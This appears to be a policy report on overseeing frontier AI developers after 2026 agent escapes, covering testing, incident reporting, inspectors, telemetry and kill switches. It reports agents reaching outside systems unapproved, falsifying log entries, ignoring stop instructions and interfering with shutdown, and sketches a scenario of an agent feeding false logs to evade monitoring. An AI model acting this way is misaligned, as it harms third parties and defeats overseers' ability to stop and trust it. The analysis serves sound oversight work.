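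Access that developers grant voluntarily has already produced results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR's November review of Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its research prompted calls for new regulation. But either company could withdraw this access.

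### Escapes during testing

Testing a model for dangerous abilities means giving it tools and removing the safeguards that normally restrain it, so a mistake in the test environment matters far more than it would with an ordinary product. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that the institute had not approved. AISI is one of the most experienced public testers, so a government cannot assume that tests will be safe just because its own officials run them.

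Companies have also had trouble isolating their test environments. The Anthropic models that got into three organisations' systems reached the internet from test environments the company believed were sealed. Misconfigured evaluations also caused incidents at Meta and Google. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, then strengthened its test systems and set new requirements for outside testers before resuming.

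Testers can also leak what a developer entrusts to them. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using AI models through a badly secured tool on one researcher's server. The key worked only for models that were already public. METR believes that the attackers did not obtain developers' sensitive data, although some sensitive model output had been accessible in principle. METR takes confidentiality seriously, and its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its staff. An agency with access to several competing developers' systems would be a much more attractive target.

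A government that compels testing should therefore guarantee at least the following:

- Someone who did not design the test confirms beforehand that the environment has no route to outside systems.
- A person watches the test and can stop it, and the developer can stop inference independently.
- The tester keeps a log that the model cannot change. In an EU evaluation, where officials can have the developer's own logging switched off, it could be the only record.
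- If an agent gets out, the tester immediately tells both the developer and any organisation whose systems it entered.

It is much less clear who would pay if an official test harmed an outsider. The victim could sue the developer for negligence, but the developer would answer that it had neither ordered nor run the test. The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, except over decisions that involve policy judgment. Officials would probably argue that choosing how to test a dangerous model is such a decision. The act also does not cover contractors, so after an outsourced test the victim might have to sue a small nonprofit with little money.

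Any law that requires testing should settle in advance who is liable if a test causes harm. The fairest rule would probably hold whoever controls the test environment responsible for what escapes from it. The government would compensate people harmed by tests it had ordered, including tests run by contractors, and could recover the money from a developer that had concealed something important about its model.

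### Officials or independent evaluators

Government testers can use classified knowledge about cyberattacks and weapons, and with a suitable law they would not need a company's goodwill. But they struggle to hire specialists, and their superiors may ignore them, as the Commerce Department did in June if Anthropic's account is accurate. Intelligence agencies might also want to use a dangerous ability rather than have the developer remove it.

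Independent evaluators can publish what they find and often know the models better, but the companies decide whether to let them in. Wijk and colleagues openly say they were conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The investigators seem to have acted honestly, but oversight should not depend on people resisting that pressure every time.

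Financial ties create a similar problem. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, though both accept free computing. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet it pays Accenture, a large consulting firm, directly for evaluation work, and the two run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic, but it has a reason to keep the relationship friendly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire before Goodfire became one of its assessors.

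A private tester hired by a government can still have these conflicts. In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, authorized Scale AI, a company that sells training data, to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute. Four months later, Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI and hired its chief executive to lead Meta's AI work.

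The best arrangement would probably combine the two. Developers would pay a levy to a public body, which would choose the evaluator for each case and use its legal powers to obtain access. The evaluator would test the system, publish a redacted report and give officials the full version. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. For AI, the main obstacle is the small number of qualified evaluators, many of whom have worked with the same few developers. The public body would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and might still have to accept some conflicts.

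### Forty-five days before release

Congress has considered compulsory testing before release but has not enacted it. In September 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The bill would have required developers of advanced systems to submit information to the department before deployment, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Hawley's office, 2025). A year later, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to models before their release.

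Forty-five days would be 50% longer than the maximum in President Trump's voluntary process, and more than twice the longest continuous access that OpenAI gave any outside tester in 2025. It would be long enough to run a test like the three-week one of OpenAI's monitoring and act on the results, but too short for an assessment like Apollo's, which is due to take four months. Developers would object that six weeks is a long delay when rivals release new models every few months, and that it keeps better tools from the people who defend computer systems.

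The 45-day bill, like any pre-release rule, would not have covered OpenAI's research model. A rule that gave officials access before a developer first used a model internally, or before it tested the model's cyber abilities with the safeguards off, would have covered it. Such a rule would apply to much more of a company's research, and officials would have to examine many models that never become products.

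## How closely, and for how long, may a government monitor the developer?

The incidents of 2026 justify permanently requiring the largest developers to report escapes and keep their logs. They also justify closer supervision for a limited period after a serious failure. The case for sending an agency a live feed of customers' activity is much weaker, because most known escapes happened during the companies' own training and test runs.

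### What each kind of monitoring would have revealed

Incident reports are the lightest form of monitoring, and a company can file one only after it notices a problem. Under a 48-hour rule, the government would have had a report on the Hugging Face breach by 22 July, a day after OpenAI's public statement. The rule would have helped more in the Medicare case, where the report would have arrived about four weeks earlier.

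A log-retention rule would require developers to keep records of what their agents did and produce them on request. It would have been most useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI system had broken in but not whose it was. Officials could have told the few developers with models this capable to search their logs for connections to Hugging Face, which might have identified OpenAI a few days sooner. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.

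Developers would have to keep the logs for longer than it usually takes to notice a problem. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare access. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that took longer to come out. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic disclosed the incident in October. A year seems a sensible minimum for logs of internal runs.

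Periodic audits would probably not have caught any of these escapes as they happened. An auditor who checked once a year might have reported on the July breach many months later. Audits are better at finding weaknesses beforehand, such as a test environment with a route to the internet, if the auditor tests the environment rather than just reading the company's policy on it.

A resident inspector, who works at the company every day, could have heard about the warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, but only if someone had reported them. In the Medicare case, an inspector would probably have done no better than OpenAI's own staff.

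Live telemetry, in which an agency receives records as the agents work, is the most intrusive form of monitoring. An agency using it could in principle have seen the agents reach the public internet on 8 July. But OpenAI had the same information and its security alert came on 19 July, so the agency would have needed a better alarm than the company's. The Medicare agent would have been harder to spot, because its task was to look up health statistics and visiting a health statistics website was a normal way to start.

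### What state law already requires

Three states have passed laws on reporting by frontier developers. The laws' main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
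| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. California and Illinois shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

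SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". GovAI notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. One could argue that the breach fits the fourth category because some of the agents falsified log entries, but the investigators found only small experiments of this kind. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

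*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and aims to give the state evidence for future policy. The gap matters because the law did not require a report to the state on the best-known escape of the year.

Other parts of SB 53 do apply to unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also follow their own published safety frameworks, which must cover internal use and the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company that ignored its framework before an escape could therefore face a penalty even if it had no duty to report the escape, though a $1 million penalty is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

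SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers to the attorney general or federal authorities. Such employees could have been the fastest source of information in July, since some staff had seen the signs in May. The law's special protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law applies to others. The panel that advised Governor Newsom in November would extend the special protection to contractors and former employees, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

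Illinois is the only one of the three states to require audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks compliance with the law and the company's internal controls, and must have technical expertise in AI safety. The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill.

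In 2026 California passed two laws about AI auditors. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law seems to oblige a developer to hire an auditor, so the panel recommended making independent verification mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, with the state setting the baseline standards. State standards would fix a weakness in auditing a company against its own framework, which is that a company can pass easily by promising little.

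Federal officials have asked for more without changing the law. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

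### Fifteen days or forty-eight hours

California's panel would cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours. The best reason for the change is that an escaped agent may still be active or may have left an open weakness in someone else's system. After 15 days, a warning to the victim may be useless. New York and Illinois have already set a 72-hour deadline, so large developers will need a fast process anyway.

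The main objection to a short deadline is that early reports are often wrong, as OpenAI's first email to Australia seems to have been. Meeting the deadline also takes time from the people trying to contain the incident. When SB 53 passed, the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, complained that the law made developers spend significant time and resources on "hypothetical risks", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

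These objections support a short first report more than a late one. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports. A company could state within 48 hours which systems an agent had entered and whether the company had stopped it, and explain the causes later. The state would have to treat honest mistakes in the first report leniently, or lawyers would put as little in it as possible.

When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days run from "discovering" a critical safety incident, which gives a company some room to keep investigating before it concedes that it has discovered one. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

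A shorter deadline would also not affect events that the law doesn't cover. The panel would therefore extend reporting to loss-of-control events such as the July breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). GovAI would also include near misses. It suggests trying out a safe harbour, which would give companies some protection from penalties if they report early and candidly. American aviation has worked this way since the 1970s. Pilots report near misses to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. An AI version should probably not protect a company that has ignored the same problem before.

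Even a broad reporting duty on frontier developers would miss some escapes. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this as a reason to collect reports about smaller models too. Those reports would have to come mostly from victims and security researchers, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what other people's copies are doing.

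### Three precedents for long supervision

After a serious failure, a government may want to watch one company more closely than the rest of its industry. American authorities have done this for decades, with mixed results.

The FTC often settles a case with a consent order, in which the company agrees to change its practices without necessarily admitting wrongdoing. The order normally lasts 20 years. In privacy and security cases, the company usually has to pay an outside assessor, who typically reports every two years, and the fee is rarely public.

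Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, found the company's privacy controls effective for the two years to February 2017. But Facebook had known since December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 and imposed a stricter order, under which the assessor may not rely primarily on what management says. In 2023 the FTC said a new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The case suggests that 20 years of supervision achieves little if the supervised company supplies most of the evidence.

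An order against an AI developer would also have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable data security without defining that standard. An order requiring OpenAI to keep its models under reasonable control could fail for the same reason.

A corporate monitor is an outsider, usually a lawyer with a team, who checks whether a company is carrying out a court order or a deal with prosecutors. A judge can appoint one through an injunction in a civil case or as a condition of probation after a conviction. More often, the company accepts a monitor to avoid a trial, and the court has a smaller role. Most monitors stay for two or three years, and the company pays them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could end with a monitor if the state wins or the company settles.

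A court appointed a monitor for Apple in 2013 after the company lost an e-book price-fixing case. Apple fought him in court and complained about his $138,432 bill for the first two weeks. Two years later, the Justice Department recommended ending the monitoring because Apple had put meaningful antitrust policies in place, although the company's relationship with the monitor had remained difficult.

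The record of Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian power company, is much worse. A jury convicted it of safety violations after a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people, and in 2017 it began five years of probation with a monitor. The monitor's inspectors found dangerous trees near power lines that the company's contractors had missed. Yet during the probation the company's equipment started a fire for which it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. When the probation ended, the judge called the company "a continuing menace to California". Containing AI agents seems closer to this case than to Apple's, because it requires making a large technical system safe, which is much harder than writing better policies.

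At nuclear power plants, government inspectors work on site for as long as the plant operates. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspect the plants it licenses, and the commission's regulations require operators to give inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. The commission has normally kept at least two resident inspectors at each site, and limits each inspector to seven years at one plant to keep them from becoming too close to the operator. Operators pay an annual fee of roughly $5 million per reactor, which also covers much of the commission's other work.

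Serious events at American reactors have become much rarer since the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed, because the industry set up its own inspection body around the same time. Resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also missed corrosion that continued for years while they were on site. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining.

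The resident inspector fits AI best of the three precedents, because inspectors see the work directly and answer to the government. The METR team now working inside Anthropic has a similar role, but only by invitation. Congress or a state would have to pass a law authorising inspectors, since AI developers need no operating licence. The same law should let inspectors insist that a company deal with a warning.

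### Why a live feed is different

A business that asks an agent to sort out its accounts must give the agent access to them. The agent's log may then contain the customer's instructions, the files the agent opened and the passwords it used to reach other systems. An official who checks the log for misbehavior by the agent would see all of this too. Reports, audits and inspections can mostly focus on the developer's own conduct, but a live feed from a public product would expose millions of people who are not suspected of anything. It would also store their private information in a government database that criminals and foreign spies would want to steal.

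Legal demands on a developer can easily extend to its users' conversations, as happened in an ordinary copyright lawsuit. In May 2025 the court hearing The New York Times' case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The requirement to keep new conversations ended in September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Removing names helps protect users, but people often describe their health, work or families in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

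In the United States, the Stored Communications Act already generally bars companies that hold people's communications from volunteering the contents to the government, with exceptions for emergencies that threaten life. It is unsettled how far the act covers conversations with an AI model, so a law on telemetry should not rely on the act.

A feed limited to internal training and test runs would avoid most of these problems, because customers aren't using the model in those runs. It would have covered both the July breach and the Medicare access. OpenAI has asked California to make SB 53 require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past an outside party's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Under that proposal, the company would presumably do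 the monitoring itself.

Even a feed of internal runs would contain trade secrets, and sometimes material an agent had taken from a victim. The agency would also need enough skilled people to read the feed. An automatic alert would probably work better. The developer's system would notify the agency whenever an agent connected to a network outside its permitted area, and officials would then request the relevant logs. Such an alert on 8 July would have given OpenAI and the government three days to respond before the break-in, and the agency would not have needed to store the agents' full transcripts.

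### Limits on use and duration

Sometimes officials will still need customers' logs, for example if a public product starts attacking other systems. The developer should first remove whatever is unrelated to the incident and replace passwords and names with codes, so that investigators can still follow one account through the records. An independent evaluator should check a sample of what the developer removed, because the developer could use the filter to hide its mistakes.

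Officials should have to name the incident, the systems involved and the period they want to examine before they see any customer's content. A judge would have to approve the request, except in an emergency. A general wish to know how people use AI would not justify access. The developer should tell the affected customers once doing so no longer endangers the investigation.

The limit on reusing collected data is the hardest to enforce. A prompt that an agency collected to study an escaped agent might also reveal a customer's drug use, immigration status or political plans. In the United States, a court opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches of data that the government had gathered through foreign intelligence surveillance under legal limits. A law on AI logs should therefore bar police and intelligence agencies from searching them for other purposes, keep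 improperly obtained material out of court and require deletion once the inquiry ends. An exception for an immediate threat to life would be reasonable.

SB 53 only weakly limits how the state shares the reports it collects. Only state staff with a specific need to know may see the reports on internal use, but the attorney general or the emergency office may pass critical incident reports to the federal government or other state agencies. They must first consider trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law does not require them to consider users' privacy, and it does not restrict what the receiving agency may do with a report. These gaps matter little while the reports are short descriptions, but they would become serious if California began to collect logs.

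More intrusive monitoring should end sooner. Reporting and log retention can be permanent, because they apply to every large developer and cost little. Resident inspectors imposed after a failure could have a two-year term, renewable only if the government shows that the company has not repaired the original weakness or has failed again. A 20-year order signed in 2026 would bind a developer until 2046, when its systems may have nothing in common with the ones that escaped. Access to customers' logs should end when the incident that justified it ends, usually after weeks, and officials should have to go back to the judge for more time.

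## What would a kill switch consist of, and would it stop an escaped system?

No single switch could stop an escaped agent, because the most capable models run across many computers at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. A kill switch would instead be a set of separate controls, many of them held by different companies. Together they would probably stop a system on its developer's own servers within hours of a decision to use them. They would be much less effective against a modified copy on someone else's machines, and no combination of them could reliably reach every copy of a model whose weights are public.

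### Five places to stop a system

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the controls into levels, from chips and buildings to software and networks. At each level some organisation is technically able to carry out a stop, but it may not be the developer. Each level has both precise and blunt controls. A data centre operator, for example, could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

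In the Brown University study, Colgan and colleagues arrange similar controls as a six-step ladder, from detection to cutting the electricity, which they consider the least precise and most costly response. The table covers the controls that come after detection. Its times are rough estimates that assume people know which system to stop and are willing to act.

| Control | Who operates it | Time needed | What else it stops |
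|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an account or credential | The developer, a cloud provider or the service under attack | Seconds to minutes | Legitimate work that uses the same account |
| Stopping inference | The developer, or whoever hosts the model | Minutes for one agent, perhaps hours for a whole model | Anything from one task to every product built on the model |
| Shutting down machines or a facility | The data centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' systems in the same place |
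| Blocking network connections | The data centre operator, internet carriers and exchange points | Minutes for one address, possibly days for every route | Other traffic on the same routes |
| Cutting grid power | The electricity utility or grid operator | Minutes physically, much longer if a court must order it | Everything in the building, once backup power runs out |

The organisation under attack can often use the first control without anyone's help. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes Hugging Face's response in July as a stop that relied on a private firm's own defences. But the response did not stop the agents, which went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. An agent may also hold passwords or keys that nobody knows to revoke.

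Stopping inference is more thorough, because it halts the agent itself. A developer can stop it for a single agent, a single customer or all customers. Anthropic's response to the June export order suggests that a willing company can withdraw a model from all its customers within hours.

Telling an agent to stop is much less reliable than stopping its inference, because the instruction is only more text for the model to process. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent bulk-deleted the emails of Summer Yue, who works on the behaviour of AI agents at Meta. It kept going despite her repeated instructions to stop, and she had to cut it off. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites as a reason for emergency planning. The shutdown control therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach.

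Blocking the network leaves the model running but keeps it from acting on outside systems. That can help investigators, because switching a machine off erases its working memory. But a large data centre may have many connections, owned by different companies, and a single missed route can let the model carry on. Colgan and colleagues say the legal powers to compel all these companies are ill-suited to the purpose, untested, or both.

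### Cutting the power

Disconnecting a data centre from the electricity grid would usually not switch it off. Large data centres have batteries that take over at once and generators that start soon afterwards, often with enough fuel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Backup power is one of five failure modes they identify. The others include the difficulty of physically locating the agent and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

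In February 2025, about 40 data centres in Virginia switched to backup power at the same moment because a high-voltage line had malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. About 70 had left the grid in July 2024 when another line failed. In February, equipment that detects disturbances made the switch automatically. It would probably react the same way if a government disconnected the data centres from the grid.

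For a power cut to work, someone would have to keep the data centre's generators from starting, which normally requires the operator's help. But an operator willing to help could switch off the machines instead. Cutting the power as a last step therefore adds little to facility shutdown unless officials are prepared to enter the building or wait for the generators' fuel to run out.

Cutting power can also affect people far from the data centre, because supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment. A sudden fall in demand can be as dangerous as a failed power station. In the 2024 and 2025 events the grid operator, PJM, lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand each time and coped, but one of its senior executives worried about what would happen at 3,000. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that PJM lost that much within seconds in 2026, and *Data centers can vanish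 from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) places the event in Virginia. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the American grid, had issued a high-level warning about data centres in May. *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that such losses can cascade into widespread blackouts. Disconnecting one building would be a much smaller shock, but officials who suspected that an agent was running in several places might want to disconnect many.

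The legal obstacle is at least as serious. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped system's power quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) adds that the agent might copy itself elsewhere during the court process.

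American energy officials have emergency powers, but Congress designed them to keep electricity flowing. In July, the Energy Department told data centres to switch to backup generators to free up grid power for residents' air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The data centres were to keep their computers running, so such an order would not stop an agent on those computers.

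This finding concerns only a moderately dangerous system whose operator will not or cannot act. A data centre's owner needs no court order to switch off its own building. Colgan and colleagues also exclude emergencies that threaten civilization, in which officials might act first and deal with the law later. They argue that current proposals neglect the gap by concentrating on who should decide on a shutdown rather than on how anyone would carry it out.

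### An agent on its developer's servers

The 2026 escapes seem to belong to the easiest case, in which the model stays on machines its developer controls. OpenAI's agents apparently ran on such machines throughout the attack on Hugging Face. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that in Anthropic's three incidents, models reached the internet through an open path that an outside vendor should not have provided, which suggests that they also kept running where Anthropic had put them.

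All five controls are available in this case, and the developer usually needs only to stop inference. After that, the agent cannot use any passwords it has stolen, but someone else could. The developer therefore has to tell every organisation the agent entered, so that each can change its passwords and remove any program the agent left running.

If the developer refuses to stop the system, the data centre's operator may be able to. Developers often rent computing from cloud companies, so an official could turn to the cloud company, which physically controls the machines. Its shutdown would be slower and less precise than the developer's, because the cloud company may not know which machines run the agent and which serve paying customers.

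Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that shutting one down would probably fail if it could re-establish itself faster than people could find it and issue an order. Whether the developer can stop an escaped agent depends largely on what has moved. The software that connects a model to its tools is small and can run on a cheap rented server. If that software still sends its requests to the developer's model, the developer can stop the agent wherever the software is running. If the model's weights have been copied too, the developer's switch doesn't work on the copy.

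Copying the weights is harder, because a frontier model's weights are very large files and need specialised hardware to run. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a stolen copy are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that train such models.

### A licensed model on rented machines

Colgan and colleagues' main scenario is harder because responsibility is split among three companies. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the altered agent or the machines it runs on.

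Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's own verified billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

The developer could stop every copy of the model on its own servers without affecting the escaped copy. Revoking credentials would help individual victims, but the agent could return with a credential that nobody had found. Blocking the network would work if the data centre had few connections or if its operator cut the firm's machines off at the source. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not require the mid-sized firm to keep a working shutdown control, because the firm would probably fall below the bill's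 revenue threshold.

The firm and the data centre's operator have the most promising controls. The firm can end the program that runs the model, if somebody persuades it to distrust its own logs. If it refuses, the operator can switch off the firm's machines without affecting other tenants, provided it knows which machines they are. The firm could sue an operator that acted on a false report, so the operator might wait for a court order while the agent reached more victims.

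Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the ordinary controls might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control. They add that a capable system could deliberately cause any of these failures by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. The scenario is invented, and no known incident has combined all its elements. Still, agents falsified log entries in July, so false monitoring data is a realistic worry.

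A developer could reduce the problem by using the licence contract to require the customer to keep a tested way to stop the agent, name someone who will answer the phone at any hour, and let the data centre act on a joint request from the developer and an affected organisation. These terms would remove some of the delay, but they would not restore the developer's own ability to shut the agent down.

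### A model anyone can download

There is no central place from which to shut down every copy of an open-weight model. Each copy has its own operator, and some operators may want to keep theirs secret. A cooperative operator can stop inference on its own copy, and a data centre can switch off machines that someone has identified.

The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, which leave traces in rental and electricity bills, but smaller ones run on an ordinary laptop. University of Toronto researchers showed that a computer worm could use models on local machines, so there would be no data centre to shut down. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI now runs on phones, laptops and company networks, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

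Defence therefore has to shift to the organisations the agent targets. They can fix the weakness it uses, change the passwords it has stolen and block the network addresses it connects from. Those measures can protect one organisation well without stopping the agent elsewhere.

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, explored three technical options for the extreme case of a rogue AI that has spread across the world. The first is to set off a nuclear explosion high above the ground, creating an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The second is to shut down the global internet, and the third is to deploy specialised AI tools against the rogue system. The first two would also disable systems that hospitals, food suppliers and emergency services depend on, and an internet shutdown would need cooperation from many governments. The third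 would introduce another powerful automated system during a crisis. Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and none of the options is a switch that a legislature could simply require.

### Knowing when to press it

The timelines of 2026 show that the developers took much longer to notice that their agents needed stopping than to stop them. OpenAI's agents had been on the public internet for eleven days in July when the company began stopping the runs. A faster switch that cut the final step from an hour to a minute would have shortened the escape by less than half a percent, while an alarm on the first day would have shortened it by almost its full length.

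In the other cases, there may have been nothing left to stop by the time the company discovered the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare access only in a review of old runs. Anthropic's three incidents dated back to April, but Lieu's office notes that the company found them only when it reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Even a perfect kill switch would not have helped either company before those reviews, because neither knew it had a reason to use one.

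Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm from less advanced AI systems and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. In the incidents involving agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system, rather than the authority. Two language models coded the incidents, so the figures are rough, but they fit a survey reported by ITPro, in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, which ran the survey, sells data security software and has an interest in such findings. Frontier developers seem to have working controls but poor alarms, while many businesses that use agents may lack both working controls and good alarms.

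It is also unclear what an alarm should look for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, deception, manipulation of people and behaviour that protects the system from shutdown. These are the right things to worry about, but detecting them requires judging what a model is trying to do. An unauthorized internet connection, which was the useful signal in July, is much simpler to detect because software can do it without that judgement.

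A simple signal can trigger an automatic response. Gruetzemacher recommends pre-set "circuit-breakers" for accidental losses of control, similar to the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. Incidents in which a system deliberately works against people would need planned escalation, with officials authorizing each step. The July agents would have been hard to classify. They coordinated in ways nobody intended, which is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident, but some also falsified records. His framework is meant for catastrophes much larger than the July breach, and distinguishing accidental from deliberate behavior may be of little use in the first hour of any incident.

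It makes more sense to decide whether a shutdown should be automatic or need a person's approval by how much harm a false alarm would do. Pausing one test run by mistake wastes some computing time, so a developer can let software pause the run as soon as an agent makes a forbidden connection. A person should probably confirm a decision to pause a public model, because a mistake could interrupt thousands of businesses.

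After an alarm, people still have to reach the right organisation. Gruetzemacher describes RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), by Somani and colleagues, as a framework that emphasizes organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties to an incident. The Medicare case supports that emphasis, since OpenAI's warning went to an address for tips from the public. A list of emergency contacts would have been cheaper than any of the five controls, and with one, staff would probably have read the warning sooner.

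### What a shutdown drill should measure

A company can claim to have a kill switch without ever having used it under realistic conditions. Even a simple, clearly marked button can go unused in an emergency. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man was caught at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he later died. An AI emergency would be far less visible, and its stop button would be on a computer that few people know how to use.

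CSET's guide lists questions that officials would need to answer before ordering a stop, including where the incident is coming from, which control would end it with the least disruption, who operates that control, and how to verify that it worked. A drill could test whether anyone can answer them quickly. Outside testers could plant a harmless agent in the developer's systems without telling the staff when, and then measure the response.

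The most obvious measure is the time to stop, which must be counted from when the agent first does something forbidden. Suppose that happens at 9:00, an alarm sounds at 11:00, a manager orders a stop at 11:20, and the last copy stops running at 11:25. A company that counted only from the order would report a shutdown time of five minutes, even though the agent had been out of control for two hours and 25 minutes. Recording each interval separately would also show whether the company needs a better alarm, a quicker decision or a faster switch.

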